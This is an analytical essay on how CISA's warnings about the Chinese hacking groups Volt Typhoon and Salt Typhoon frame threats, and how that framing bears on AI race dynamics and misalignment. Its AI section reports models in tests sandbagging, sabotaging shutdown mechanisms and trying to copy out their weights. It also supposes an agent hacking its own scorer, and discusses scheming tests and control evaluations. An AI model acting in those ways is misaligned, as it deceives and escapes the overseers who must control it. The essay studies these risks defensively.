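# China-threat framing in US civilian cyber defense after Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, and what it means for AI safety

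## Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and CISA's warnings

Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are two hacking groups that, according to the US government, work for the Chinese state. Volt Typhoon spent years breaking into the networks of American water, energy, transport and communications companies, apparently so it could disrupt those services in a future crisis or war. Salt Typhoon broke into the largest US telephone carriers and spied on their customers. China denies responsibility for both. Much of the public record on the two groups consists of warnings that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published since 2023, usually with other agencies.

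CISA is a civilian agency created in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security. It describes itself as the operational lead for federal cybersecurity and the national coordinator for critical infrastructure, and it has far more power in the first role. It can give orders to federal civilian agencies, and its acting director, Gottumukkala (2026), told Congress in *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security* that it issued three emergency directives in 2025. It offers local governments and infrastructure companies assessments, exercises, technical assistance and threat reports, much of it free. Private companies still report intrusions to CISA voluntarily. A 2022 law would require many of them to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24, but the rule implementing it was still awaiting White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's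 *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CISA leaves offensive operations to the military's Cyber Command but shares intelligence with it, as Gottumukkala told lawmakers in remarks reported by Cybersecurity Dive.

This leaves CISA working largely by persuasion. It cannot order a water utility to replace an old router, so it has to convince the utility's managers to do so. Its private channels for persuading them have also narrowed. In 2025 the Trump administration abolished the legal framework that let government and infrastructure owners coordinate in confidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). In early 2026 the administration was reportedly still considering a replacement. CISA's public statements and their wording therefore matter a good deal.

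### Volt Typhoon

The group came to light in May 2023. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft had seen hackers it linked to the Chinese government stealing data from infrastructure organizations in Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific. CISA and its partners published a joint advisory the same month. Joint advisories are public technical warnings signed by several agencies, often from several countries, and typically describe how the intruders work and what network administrators should look for. The title of this one, *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land to Evade Detection*, named both the culprit and the method.

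Living off the land means intruding with a network's own legitimate tools, which leaves few traces. For example, Volt Typhoon's operators used a built-in Windows utility that takes a snapshot of a disk. Windows normally locks the file that holds the scrambled passwords of every account on a network while the server is running, but the operators could copy it from the snapshot and then crack the passwords on their own computers. They rarely used malicious programs that antivirus software might flag, and their activity would often look much like routine maintenance in the logs.

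*PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, written by CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, gave the fullest official account in February 2024. The US energy, environment and transport-security agencies also signed it, as did the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The American agencies had confirmed break-ins at multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater, on the mainland and in territories including Guam. In some networks they found signs that the intruders had kept their access for at least five years. Some victims were small organizations with weak security that supplied larger organizations or important locations.

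The agencies publicly attributed the intrusions to Chinese state-sponsored hackers and also made a claim about their purpose. They wrote that the choice of targets and the pattern of behavior were "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage", and they assessed with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning, which means gaining access to a network now so that one can disrupt it later. For example, a hacker might obtain a working password for a city's water controls and hold it without using it.

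The evidence for that reading was mostly what the intruders did after they got in. They studied an organization first, then entered through a flaw in an internet-facing router, firewall or remote-access device. Once inside, they obtained an administrator's password, moved to the server that manages all the accounts, and copied the password file. After that they did very little except come back to check that their passwords still worked. At one victim they probably copied the file from three servers over four years, and at another they copied it twice in nine months. Private security firms also saw them explore networks without taking data. They did seek access to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power controls. They tried the default passwords that equipment makers ship, and in one confirmed case they got into a control system and were in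 a position to move to a second.

This is decent evidence, but the conclusion about intent is still an inference. The agencies reported no case of Volt Typhoon switching anything off. Canada's cyber center, one of the signatories, judged that the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure. It worried mainly that disruption in the US would also affect Canada.

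On the same day, CISA and its partners published a companion guide to detecting living-off-the-land techniques "regardless of threat actor". CISA also separately advised makers of home and small-office routers on designing safer products. In March 2024, CISA and its partners, now including the US Treasury, published a fact sheet for infrastructure executives rather than the engineers who maintain the networks. It repeated the assessment about disruption in a crisis, called the risk urgent, and set out what executives should do first.

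Volt Typhoon hid its traffic by routing it through the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked devices that consisted mainly of vulnerable Cisco and Netgear routers, according to the UK's NCSC. The FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the botnet in an operation they made public in early 2024, but the security company SecurityScorecard found that it later reappeared. By April 2026, CISA was warning about such covert networks in general in an advisory with the UK, Germany, Japan and others, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

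On 28 October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, described a better system that Volt Typhoon had built, which the lab calls Silent Train. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reported that the group had used it since late 2023 and relied on it more heavily after the FBI's operation. Silent Train creates temporary networks. An operator starts from a rented server outside the United States, passes through hijacked devices abroad, and exits through one or more hijacked devices inside the United States, so the victim sees a connection from an American address. A chain can have six hops in all. The operators could assemble a new chain in under two minutes, used it for about four hours on average, and cleaned up afterwards. The system is very hard to take down because it has no permanent infrastructure to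 seize.

The operators kept Silent Train for their most sensitive work. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes how they used it to exploit zero-days (flaws with no fix yet) in the products administrators use to manage a whole network from one place. Whoever controls such a product can skip most of the slow, conspicuous work of moving from machine to machine. Each session typically targeted one to five organizations. The targets were most often in Hawaii, California and Texas, which all host military installations, defense contractors and communications links that US forces in the Indo-Pacific depend on.

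Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims over three years. Its lead researcher, Michael Horka, cautioned that this number should not be treated as a full count, because chains that last only a few hours are easy to miss. The findings reflect one company's view of traffic across its own part of the internet, but researchers at Cisco separately described a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who said the operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

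### Salt Typhoon

News of the telephone breaches broke in late 2024. According to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, US officials have alleged that the hackers targeted nine telecommunications companies, including Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen, and stole call recordings and a large quantity of call records. Call records show who phoned whom and when, which is valuable to an intelligence service even without the conversation. *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, by the political scientists Lonergan and Poznansky (2025), cites reports that the intruders also reached the cell phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, then president-elect and vice president-elect.

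In December 2024 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued guidance for the engineers who run communications networks. They described a "broad and significant cyber espionage campaign" by a group affiliated with China, and recommended measures such as patching vulnerable equipment. They also said the hackers had compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The theft of call records was much larger, but the two are compatible if the intruders collected records in bulk and listened to only a few targets.

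A longer joint advisory followed in August 2025, with findings from investigations in several countries up to that July. CISA and its partners said the hackers had exploited routers that are hard to monitor, including the large ones at the core of carriers' networks and those connecting carriers to their customers. The hackers often altered the routers' software and settings to stay hidden. Besides telecommunications, the campaign had reached government, transportation, lodging and defense networks. The agencies attributed the activity to the Chinese state but did not adopt the name Salt Typhoon, saying only that the activity overlapped with what industry calls by that name.

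In February 2026, Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, estimated that Salt Typhoon's intrusions had affected more than 80 countries (CyberScoop, *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are ‘still very much ongoing’*, 2026). He thought that companies that had worked early with the FBI and CISA had done best at limiting the damage. He also said the threat from the group and from Chinese intelligence more widely was "still very, very much ongoing". His remarks do not establish whether intruders remain inside any particular American carrier.

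Machtinger also acknowledged that the hackers had mostly exploited basic weaknesses. CISA had known about such weaknesses since at least June 2022, when it received a report it had commissioned that described US telecommunications infrastructure as being in a "perilous and untenable situation" and open to compromise from anywhere in the world. Bloomberg News reported that CISA kept the report from the public for four years and resisted pressure from Congress to release it. Reuters relayed Bloomberg's account in November 2026, when the report surfaced in a lawsuit. Senator Ron Wyden has argued that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards on phone companies and prevent the hacks. That is hard to know, since Congress could have had the report and still done nothing.

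American policy had concentrated on Chinese equipment. Martin (2025), who used to run the UK's NCSC, points out in *Typhoons in Cyberspace* that Congress responded to Salt Typhoon by confirming a $3 billion program to replace Chinese-made telecommunications equipment, although every part of the campaign exploited Western-made equipment. However, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that a House investigation found three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data center space and network links in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Appearing on a route does not show that the network was the means of entry, so Martin's point seems to hold.

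### Sabotage and spying

Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon have similar names only because Microsoft names hacking groups by the country it links them to, in this case China. American politicians have still tended to conflate the two. Shortly before he became national security adviser, Mike Waltz went in a single sentence from Chinese data theft to "cyber time bombs" in water systems, grids and ports, and called for a more offensive approach to both.

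Lonergan and Poznansky think this is a mistake, because spying and preparation for sabotage call for different responses. China already has the information from Salt Typhoon, so it is too late to deter that operation. Deterring the next one would be difficult because the intelligence is very valuable to Beijing and states grudgingly accept that they all spy on one another. When Chinese hackers took the personnel records of millions of US federal employees in 2015, the director of national intelligence said that one had to "kind of salute" them. Lonergan and Poznansky would therefore treat Salt Typhoon as a counterintelligence problem, by removing the intruders, rebuilding the weak equipment, and making the next theft harder and less rewarding.

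The most serious harm Volt Typhoon could do has not happened yet, so the United States can still try to deter it. China would probably use its access only in a crisis or war, so on this account the first task is to deter the war. If that failed, and China expected to fight the United States directly over Taiwan, little would stop it from trying to disable military targets, so the sensible course is to make those targets resilient in advance. It is less clear whether China would attack civilian services. It might hold back for fear of rallying the American public, or because Washington had credibly threatened comparable harm, though it is hard to signal a cyber threat without revealing the capability. Martin reaches a similar conclusion more simply, arguing that the United States gains too much from its own espionage to punish China's on principle, and that with Volt Typhoon China has not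 yet done anything to retaliate against.

The distinction is sound as policy, but Silent Train has made it somewhat less clear in practice. Volt Typhoon's operators used those chains to extract data as well as to keep access, and their victims included telecommunications providers, defense contractors and universities with military ties, all of which are worth spying on. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* that officials now describe the group's targets as good for both gathering intelligence and causing physical damage. A foothold in a network can serve either purpose. This perhaps matters less to CISA than to the White House, because CISA's job is much the same in both cases. It helps the victim find the intruders, remove them and fix the weakness that let them in.

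### From network defense to AI

This work is defensive, but many of CISA's best-known warnings since 2023 name China in the title. They circulate in a country whose leaders see themselves as competing with China in most advanced technologies, including AI. Below, "China-threat framing" means presenting a security problem mainly as something the Chinese state or Chinese companies are doing.

The China-threat framing matters to people who worry about AI safety because they fear race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to move faster and accept more risk because each fears the other will get ahead. For example, an American AI company might cut its safety testing from three months to three weeks because its executives expect a Chinese competitor to release first, and the testing would suffer even if they were wrong about the competitor.

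They also worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends or takes actions that its developers and operators did not intend. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to get the best possible score on a test, and the agent might break into the computer that scores it. The intrusion could look much like the work of a skilled human hacker, with stolen passwords and deleted logs. Because no foreign government ordered it, a security team that began by asking which country was responsible would be investigating the wrong suspects.

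Does CISA stay out of the race with China if it only defends but so often warns about China? And what happens when it warns about AI in the same way, given that some of the danger may come from the AI systems themselves?

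## The case for naming China

The officials who issued the warnings think that naming China is part of defending against it. They made the case most fully on 31 January 2024, when the heads of CISA, the FBI, the NSA and the White House cyber office testified together before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In her written testimony, *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security*, CISA's then director Jen Easterly (2024) wrote that the agency was already helping several infrastructure companies that Volt Typhoon had broken into, and that Chinese hackers were "almost certainly capable" of disrupting services such as pipelines and railways. At the hearing, she recalled the 2021 ransomware attack that cut off a fuel pipeline to the East Coast for several days, and asked lawmakers to imagine the same thing happening to many pipelines at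 once, along with phones, trains and drinking water (transcript in House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security*, 2024).

Trump administration officials have continued to use similar terms. Gottumukkala told a House committee that China's cyber strategy centers on pre-positioning, according to The Hawk's *China remains most persistent cyber threat to American civilian infrastructure*. In the autumn of 2026, CISA and its partners named a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, as supporting hacking campaigns around the world. ExecutiveGov reported that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure so they could disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing".

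These officials give four different reasons for naming the country, and some are better than others.

### Hunting for known habits

Easterly wrote that CISA wanted to create a "virtuous cycle". When its staff find Chinese hackers in one company's network, they add what they learn about the hackers' methods to CISA's guidance. Other companies use the guidance to find more intrusions, and CISA learns from those too.

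Salt Typhoon is probably the best example. In CISA's *Strengthening America's Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats*, a post from early 2025, Easterly explained that CISA staff had earlier found the same hackers in federal networks. That discovery and tips from industry let law enforcement obtain copies of servers the hackers had rented. The copies showed how far the campaign reached, so the government could notify companies it knew or suspected were victims. None of this would have worked if investigators had treated each break-in as the separate work of an unknown attacker.

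*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, August 2025), an advisory on Salt Typhoon, gives companies long and specific recommendations, so it is a good test of how much such advice depends on knowing who the intruder is.

Some of them are useful only against these particular hackers. The agencies listed about 90 internet addresses that the hackers had used since 2021, and digital fingerprints for the custom programs they used to move stolen files. The agencies also described the hackers' habits. When the hackers recorded a router's traffic, they often named the recording "mycap". When they edited a router's list of permitted addresses, they tended to use list number 20, or 50 or 10 if 20 was already taken. An administrator can search for all of these.

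The advice on removing the hackers also depends on who they are. The agencies warned that these hackers often break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them. A company should therefore try to find every foothold and then close them all at once, because closing one might alert the hackers while they still have others. Closing each foothold immediately would make more sense against hackers who steal what they can and leave.

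Most of the preventive advice would be the same for any attacker. Companies should change default passwords, switch off services they don't use, install updates, manage network equipment from a separate network, and send logs to a central server. Companies still need this advice, because the hackers routinely got into routers where both the username and the password were "cisco".

The patching advice is only partly specific to these hackers. The agencies named five flaws to fix first because the hackers had exploited them. Other attackers could exploit the same flaws, and one had been public since 2018, but a company with hundreds of outstanding updates needs some way to decide which to install first.

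The argument for naming China is therefore strong for finding intruders but much weaker for keeping them out. The specific clues also go out of date. The agencies warned that some of the IP addresses might no longer be in use and asked companies to check them before blocking anything. Volt Typhoon's Silent Train chains are short-lived, which makes lists of addresses even less useful.

A bigger problem is that none of these clues depends on the intruder's nationality. Throughout the technical part of the advisory, the agencies call the hackers "APT actors". APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a skilled and patient group. A search for "mycap" works just as well if nobody knows where the group is from, so the "virtuous cycle" is a reason to track groups rather than to name their country.

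Knowing the country does help in other ways. A hotel chain might not expect a foreign intelligence service to want its booking records. The agencies explained that records from phone companies, hotels and transport firms can together let Chinese intelligence follow a person's communications and movements around the world, which gives the hotel a reason to look for intruders. They also named three Chinese companies that supply China's military and intelligence services. The names don't do much for someone trying to secure a router, but they are useful to law enforcement. Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's cyber division, said of the Integrity case that the bureau goes after hackers and "the enterprises that support them".

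### Getting executives to pay

It is hard to persuade a board to replace a router that still works. Easterly told the committee that progress depended on chief executives and directors treating cyber risk as business risk, and officials evidently hoped that a concrete enemy would convince them. A water utility manager may have enough money for either a pump or a new firewall. The firewall is harder to put off until next year when the warning is that the Chinese military has got into similar utilities than when it is the familiar, vague one that hackers could get in.

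CISA and other agencies gave infrastructure companies more than 70 briefings on Chinese threats between the summer of 2023 and the hearing. The fact sheet for executives that CISA and its partners published in March 2024 took the same approach. It opens with Volt Typhoon and names China mainly to get executives to read the rest. Almost all the advice that follows is general: keeping good logs, training staff, rehearsing for emergencies and choosing suppliers carefully. The main exception is a recommendation to check suppliers for foreign ownership or influence, including by consulting US government lists of restricted foreign companies.

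This is plausible, but the public evidence that it works is thin. Easterly told Congress that nearly 7,000 organizations were using CISA's services for finding weaknesses in internet-facing systems. Her post a year later gives the same number, so either enrollment had stalled or the number hadn't been updated. She also reported nearly 30 participants in CyberSentry, a program that monitors important networks for intruders, and expected about 15 more by the end of 2024. Neither figure shows whether anyone joined because of the warnings about China.

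Officials wanted to persuade Congress as well as executives. At the same hearing Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to one even if the whole staff worked only on China. He then asked Congress not to cut the budget. His comparison may well be right, but agencies fare better in budget decisions when the threat is frightening, so they have a stake in what they tell Congress about the value of publicity.

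### Denying the attacker a result

The two broad ways to deter an attack are to threaten to punish the attacker and to make the attack unlikely to achieve anything, which leaves less reason to launch it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Redlines and China* describes the second way, deterrence by denial, as making systems more resilient and tightening security.

Easterly applied this to Taiwan. In her account, the Chinese government believes that widespread disruption in the United States would crush the public's will to defend the island. If water and electricity came back within hours, there would be less panic, and Beijing would have less to gain from trying. This is a better reason for talking about China specifically than the hunting argument, because defenders can deny an attacker its goal only if they know what that goal is. Good backups may be enough to deny a criminal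 gang its ransom. China, on this account, wants to delay a military mobilization and cause panic, so the priorities are the ports, railways and telephone networks that mobilization depends on, and the services whose loss would frighten people most.

Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, thinks this is far too much to expect of the victims. He told the Lawfare podcast that he couldn't imagine some of Volt Typhoon's victims managing deterrence by denial within the next decade. They face a military with tens of thousands of people working on the problem.

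CISA's more recent leaders partly agree. Nick Andersen, who became acting director in 2026, expects an adversary to disrupt American infrastructure and doesn't think everything can stay online, according to Utility Dive. He wants government and industry to concentrate on the systems whose loss would do the most damage. That is a reasonable answer to Cary, since denial only requires that an attack cause too little delay or panic to be worthwhile, even if some small utilities can't keep out the Chinese military. But Andersen also said a disruption would have a significant psychological effect on Americans. If so, an attack might achieve part of what China wants even if engineers restored service quickly.

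Easterly told the committee that the United States needed a credible threat of punishment as well as denial. In her 2025 post she went further and wrote that denial must come with "equally aggressive efforts to hold our adversary's critical infrastructure at risk". She meant that other parts of the government should do this, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Easterly Reflects on Time at CISA* also makes clear. Still, the head of a purely defensive agency was publicly calling for a threat to Chinese infrastructure roughly like the one she accused Volt Typhoon of posing to American infrastructure.

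### Telling the public

The remaining argument is that leaving China out misleads the public, even if nothing said is false. Harry Coker, then the national cyber director, told the committee that the American public needed to be aware of the threat, and Wray complained of "far too little public focus" on it. If the government knew that a foreign military had access to a city's water controls and told residents only that utilities should update their equipment, the statement would be true, but residents would badly misjudge the danger. They also couldn't ask sensible questions about the utility's budget or American policy on Taiwan.

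The case for naming China seems right but incomplete. CISA's long refusal to release the 2022 report on weak telephone networks is one example of silence. Wray also took some care in naming China, saying that he meant the government, not the Chinese people or Chinese Americans, who are often victims of the Chinese Communist Party.

But naming China doesn't guarantee that the public gets an accurate picture. Mike Gallagher, the committee's chairman, compared the intrusions to bombs placed on bridges and said their sole purpose was to be ready to destroy American infrastructure. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, said the purpose was to install malware that would cause disruption once activated. CISA told executives in a March fact sheet that Volt Typhoon does not rely on malware to keep its access. A utility looking for malware could easily have missed an intruder using a stolen password.

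Officials can also convey the stakes without naming a country. In September 2026 Andersen told a conference that his listeners might one day have to explain to their families why they hadn't done enough. The remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk* refer only to adversaries. Honesty requires the government to disclose who it thinks is responsible when that matters to the public, but it can do so without leading every technical warning with China.

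### Telling defense from offense

Even if naming China is useful at home, it might still make the rivalry worse. The best reason to think that CISA's work doesn't worsen it comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) asks when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less secure. In a security dilemma, a country that wants only to be left alone might buy tanks, and its neighbor, which can't be sure the tanks won't cross the border, buys its own.

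Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether anyone can tell the two apart. A country that builds fixed fortifications instead of buying tanks becomes safer without threatening its neighbor, because fortifications can't be used to invade. It also shows that it isn't planning an invasion, since a country that was would have spent the money on something else.

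Combining the two gives four situations. The worst is when attack is easier than defense and looks the same, so even peaceful states must arm quickly and fear each other. The best is when defense is easier and looks different from attack. If defense is easier but looks the same, states still alarm each other, but the danger is smaller because attacks tend to fail. If attack is easier but looks different, peaceful states can protect themselves without frightening anyone, although an aggressor remains dangerous.

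Cyber defense as Easterly described it seems closest to the last of these. She told the committee that Chinese hackers exploit very basic flaws and that "we've made it easy on them", so attackers have the advantage. But CISA's work is easy to recognize as defense. Changing the password on a pump in Ohio doesn't help anyone cut the power in Shanghai. CISA also publishes most of its advice, so a Chinese water company could follow the guide to detecting intruders as easily as an American one. If Beijing saw only CISA helping companies remove hackers from their own networks, it would have little reason to feel threatened.

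Jervis himself pointed out that defensive weapons can support an attack, citing the Egyptian air defenses that made the 1973 attack on Israel possible. Better-protected American ports would similarly make it easier for the United States to send forces to Taiwan. China might dislike that, but removing foreign hackers from a country's own water systems is about as defensive as a policy can be. According to the cybersecurity dilemma, a more recent version of the theory, states often break into foreign networks for defensive reasons. That would blur the line between offense and defense, but CISA doesn't break into foreign networks.

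A more serious difficulty is that Beijing sees the whole American government, not only CISA. Paul Nakasone, who then led both the NSA and Cyber Command, told the committee that publishing what an adversary is doing was one way of "imposing costs" on it. CISA signed many of the same publications. If their purpose is partly to hurt China, they are less defensive than they look. National policy has also become more aggressive. The March 2026 cyber strategy emphasized offensive operations, and in August Trump announced that federal law enforcement could work with private companies on offensive strikes against foreign hackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

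CISA has begun to talk similarly. Its own strategy, published on 26 October 2026, promises to move from passive defense to "an aggressive, anticipatory stance". ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* quotes Andersen explaining that this means eliminating adversaries' footholds in important American infrastructure before they can use them. This is still defense, and The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026) relays CyberScoop's view that the strategy mostly reaffirms what CISA already did. But the strategy also says CISA will "deprioritize threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", whereas in 2024 Coker proudly told Congress that the national strategy was threat-agnostic.

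Jervis thought the important question was what the other side can see. CISA's activities pass that test fairly easily, but the agency's new vocabulary makes them harder to recognize.

### The same case for AI

A similar argument applies to AI. Security agencies may struggle to take an interest in an AI with the wrong goals, but they understand theft and sabotage by a foreign state well. On this view, fear of China draws their attention to AI companies, and much of what they then ask for also protects against misaligned AI.

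The main thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Training can be very expensive, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's permission or safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and proposes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Its recommendations include keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, limiting access to fewer people, and preparing for disloyal insiders. RAND grades attackers mainly by what they can do, so a company could adopt the highest level without deciding which country it was worried about.

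Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has tried to raise misalignment with the agencies more directly. Its *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) is a memorandum for the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and the government's standards bodies, which the White House had asked to refine their rules for checking AI systems. The rules already required systems to be reliable, meaning that they do what their developers or users intend, and governable, meaning that those people can control them and switch them off. Apollo pointed out that a misaligned model could fail both requirements.

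Apollo was particularly concerned about scheming, where a model pursues goals of its own and hides them. In tests, models have deliberately underperformed, sabotaged their shutdown mechanisms, and tried to copy out what they believed were their own weights. An intelligence agency using such a model might receive deliberately false reports. Apollo therefore recommended that agencies test for these behaviors, first in a controlled setting and then in real but low-stakes work, before gradually moving to more sensitive work. It also recommended that they decide in advance what results they would accept.

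Apollo also recommended control evaluations. Because a model may hide its scheming, these tests assume that it is scheming and check whether the surrounding safeguards would still contain the damage. Until new rules were ready, Apollo wanted the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, to write acceptable failure rates for these tests into their prototype contracts.

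The memorandum shows that misalignment fits well into the language security agencies already use, but not that fear of China makes them listen. Apollo's argument rests on the danger of relying on an unreliable model, and would be just as good if no foreign government wanted to steal anything. US agencies have taken an interest in Chinese companies copying American models, as in their September 2026 advisory on distillation, but an agency can worry about who copies a model without worrying about how it behaves.

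### What protects against whom

The claim that the same measures work against both dangers is easier to check. Suppose three culprits try to copy a company's weights: a foreign hacker who has stolen an engineer's password, a disloyal employee who has her own, and a misaligned AI agent already running on the company's computers with permission to write and test code.

| Measure | Foreign intruder | Disloyal employee | Misaligned agent |
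|---|---|---|---|
| Keep weights on a few monitored machines and limit outgoing data | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Give each account only the access its work requires | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Require a second person to approve sensitive actions | Helps | Helps, unless two people collude | Helps, if the approver understands the request |
| Keep logs that users cannot alter | Helps | Helps | Helps |
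| Fix known software flaws | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
| Vet staff | Helps only against planted staff | Helps | No effect |
| Test the model for scheming | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |
| Search for one group's known addresses and file names | Helps until the group changes them | No effect | No effect |
| Block users by country | Helps a little | No effect | No effect |

The measures at the top work against all three because they don't depend on who is asking. If the weights are too large to copy out of the building in less than a month, and someone would notice the transfer after a day, it makes little difference whether the request came from a spy, an employee or a program. A company that introduced these measures only because it feared China would still be better protected against its own AI.

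Defenses that keep outsiders out are less useful against the employee and the agent, because both are already inside. Blocking traffic by country, the extreme case, can't stop an agent running on the company's own computers, and it isn't very effective against China either. A company that blocked every Chinese address would still have let in Silent Train's traffic, which came from American addresses.

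Testing for scheming has the opposite problem. It is one of the most important precautions against a misaligned agent, but a company worried only about foreign theft would have little reason to pay for it. Testing can also conflict with preventing theft. To protect the weights, a company should let as few people as possible near them. But Apollo argued in May 2026 that outside evaluators need deeper "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, because a model that realizes it is being tested may behave differently. A company can probably arrange this safely, for example by having evaluators work on its premises, but if China is its only concern, it may find it simpler to refuse.

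## The case that naming an adversary feeds a race and hides misalignment

Most critics of the China-threat framing accept that Chinese hackers broke into American water and telephone networks. They object to how other people use CISA's published warnings. Some think the warnings help justify aggressive policies toward China. Others, who mostly worry about AI, think the warnings make governments and AI companies hurry and focus attention on the wrong danger.

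### What an audience does with a threat

The older complaint comes from securitization theory. Securitization means presenting an issue as an existential threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarizes the standard account, which the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave in 1998. A speaker with some authority claims that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the nation. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains permission to act urgently, secretly or outside the usual rules.

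Suppose a mayor wants to award the contract for the city's water controls without inviting bids. The city council would normally refuse, but it might agree if the mayor announced that the Chinese military had hacked the pumps and could shut them off next week. Securitization theory is about the council's change of mind, and it applies whether or not anyone hacked the pumps. Calling a warning a securitizing move therefore doesn't mean the threat is fake.

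The January 2024 congressional testimony about Volt Typhoon fits much of this description. The officials who testified were the speakers, Congress and the public were the audience, and the threatened objects included the water supply and the country's ability to help defend Taiwan. The exceptional measure is harder to find. CISA mainly asked companies to install updates and change passwords, which requires no emergency powers, so its technical advisories are a weak example of securitization. Easterly's call for a credible threat against Chinese infrastructure is a stronger example.

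Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum applied the theory to computer networks in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). They noted that people who warn about cyberattacks often describe disasters that spread from one network to everything that depends on it, although nothing on that scale has happened. The same people link the disaster to everyday habits, so that an employee with a weak password seems to endanger the country. Because the evidence is technical, the public has to trust experts to interpret it. Easterly's testimony had all three features. She imagined pipelines, phones and trains failing together, she blamed very basic flaws, and few of the lawmakers could have checked an intrusion report themselves.

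Critics mainly argue that whoever names an adversary doesn't control how the audience responds. CISA may want a utility to buy a firewall, but a senator can take the same warning as a reason to attack Chinese networks. Something like this happened when Mike Waltz called for a more offensive approach and Congress confirmed money to replace Chinese equipment, neither of which CISA had advised. But American policy had focused on Chinese equipment before anyone had heard of Salt Typhoon, so Congress might have funded the replacement even after a vaguer warning.

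Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found some evidence that wording and policy are related. They studied 25 American texts about AI from government agencies, technical organizations and the press. They distinguished threat language, which identifies an antagonist and calls for urgent, exceptional action, from risk language, which describes diffuse causes of harm and calls for precautions and ordinary regulation. They then labeled passages by theme and counted how often the themes occurred together. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic".

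This is what the critics would expect, but it isn't strong evidence for their view. The sample is small, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves think that an agency's mandate and structure shape its language. An agency whose job is to fight enemies will write about enemies and weapons, and it probably wouldn't have written about regulation anyway.

### When defenders break in

A speaker's actions can also alarm a foreign audience. Jervis thought defensive measures are fairly harmless when the other side can recognize them as defensive. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, the political scientist Ben Buchanan argues that recognizing them is often impossible in cyberspace, because defenders, like attackers, break into foreign networks.

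Governments have a good defensive reason to break into foreign networks. An agency that watches only its own networks sees an attack when it arrives, or later. If it can read the hackers' computers, it may learn which flaw they intend to use next and have time to warn the victims. But an administrator on the other side who discovers the intrusion sees only a stolen password and a hidden connection, and can't tell whether the intruder came to watch or to prepare an attack. An intruder who can read files can often delete them too, so a cautious government assumes an attack is being prepared. It breaks into more foreign networks to find out what is planned, and the first government eventually discovers some of those intrusions.

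American agencies had the same problem interpreting Volt Typhoon and concluded that its purpose was disruption. Their inference was stronger than most, because a small water utility holds few secrets worth stealing. An intrusion into a defense ministry would be much harder to interpret.

CISA stays out of foreign networks, but it publishes its warnings with the NSA, whose work includes foreign intelligence. A Chinese official who reads a joint advisory listing file names and rented servers might reasonably wonder how the Americans found them. For Salt Typhoon, much of the information came from rented servers that law enforcement had copied, but Beijing cannot easily check that.

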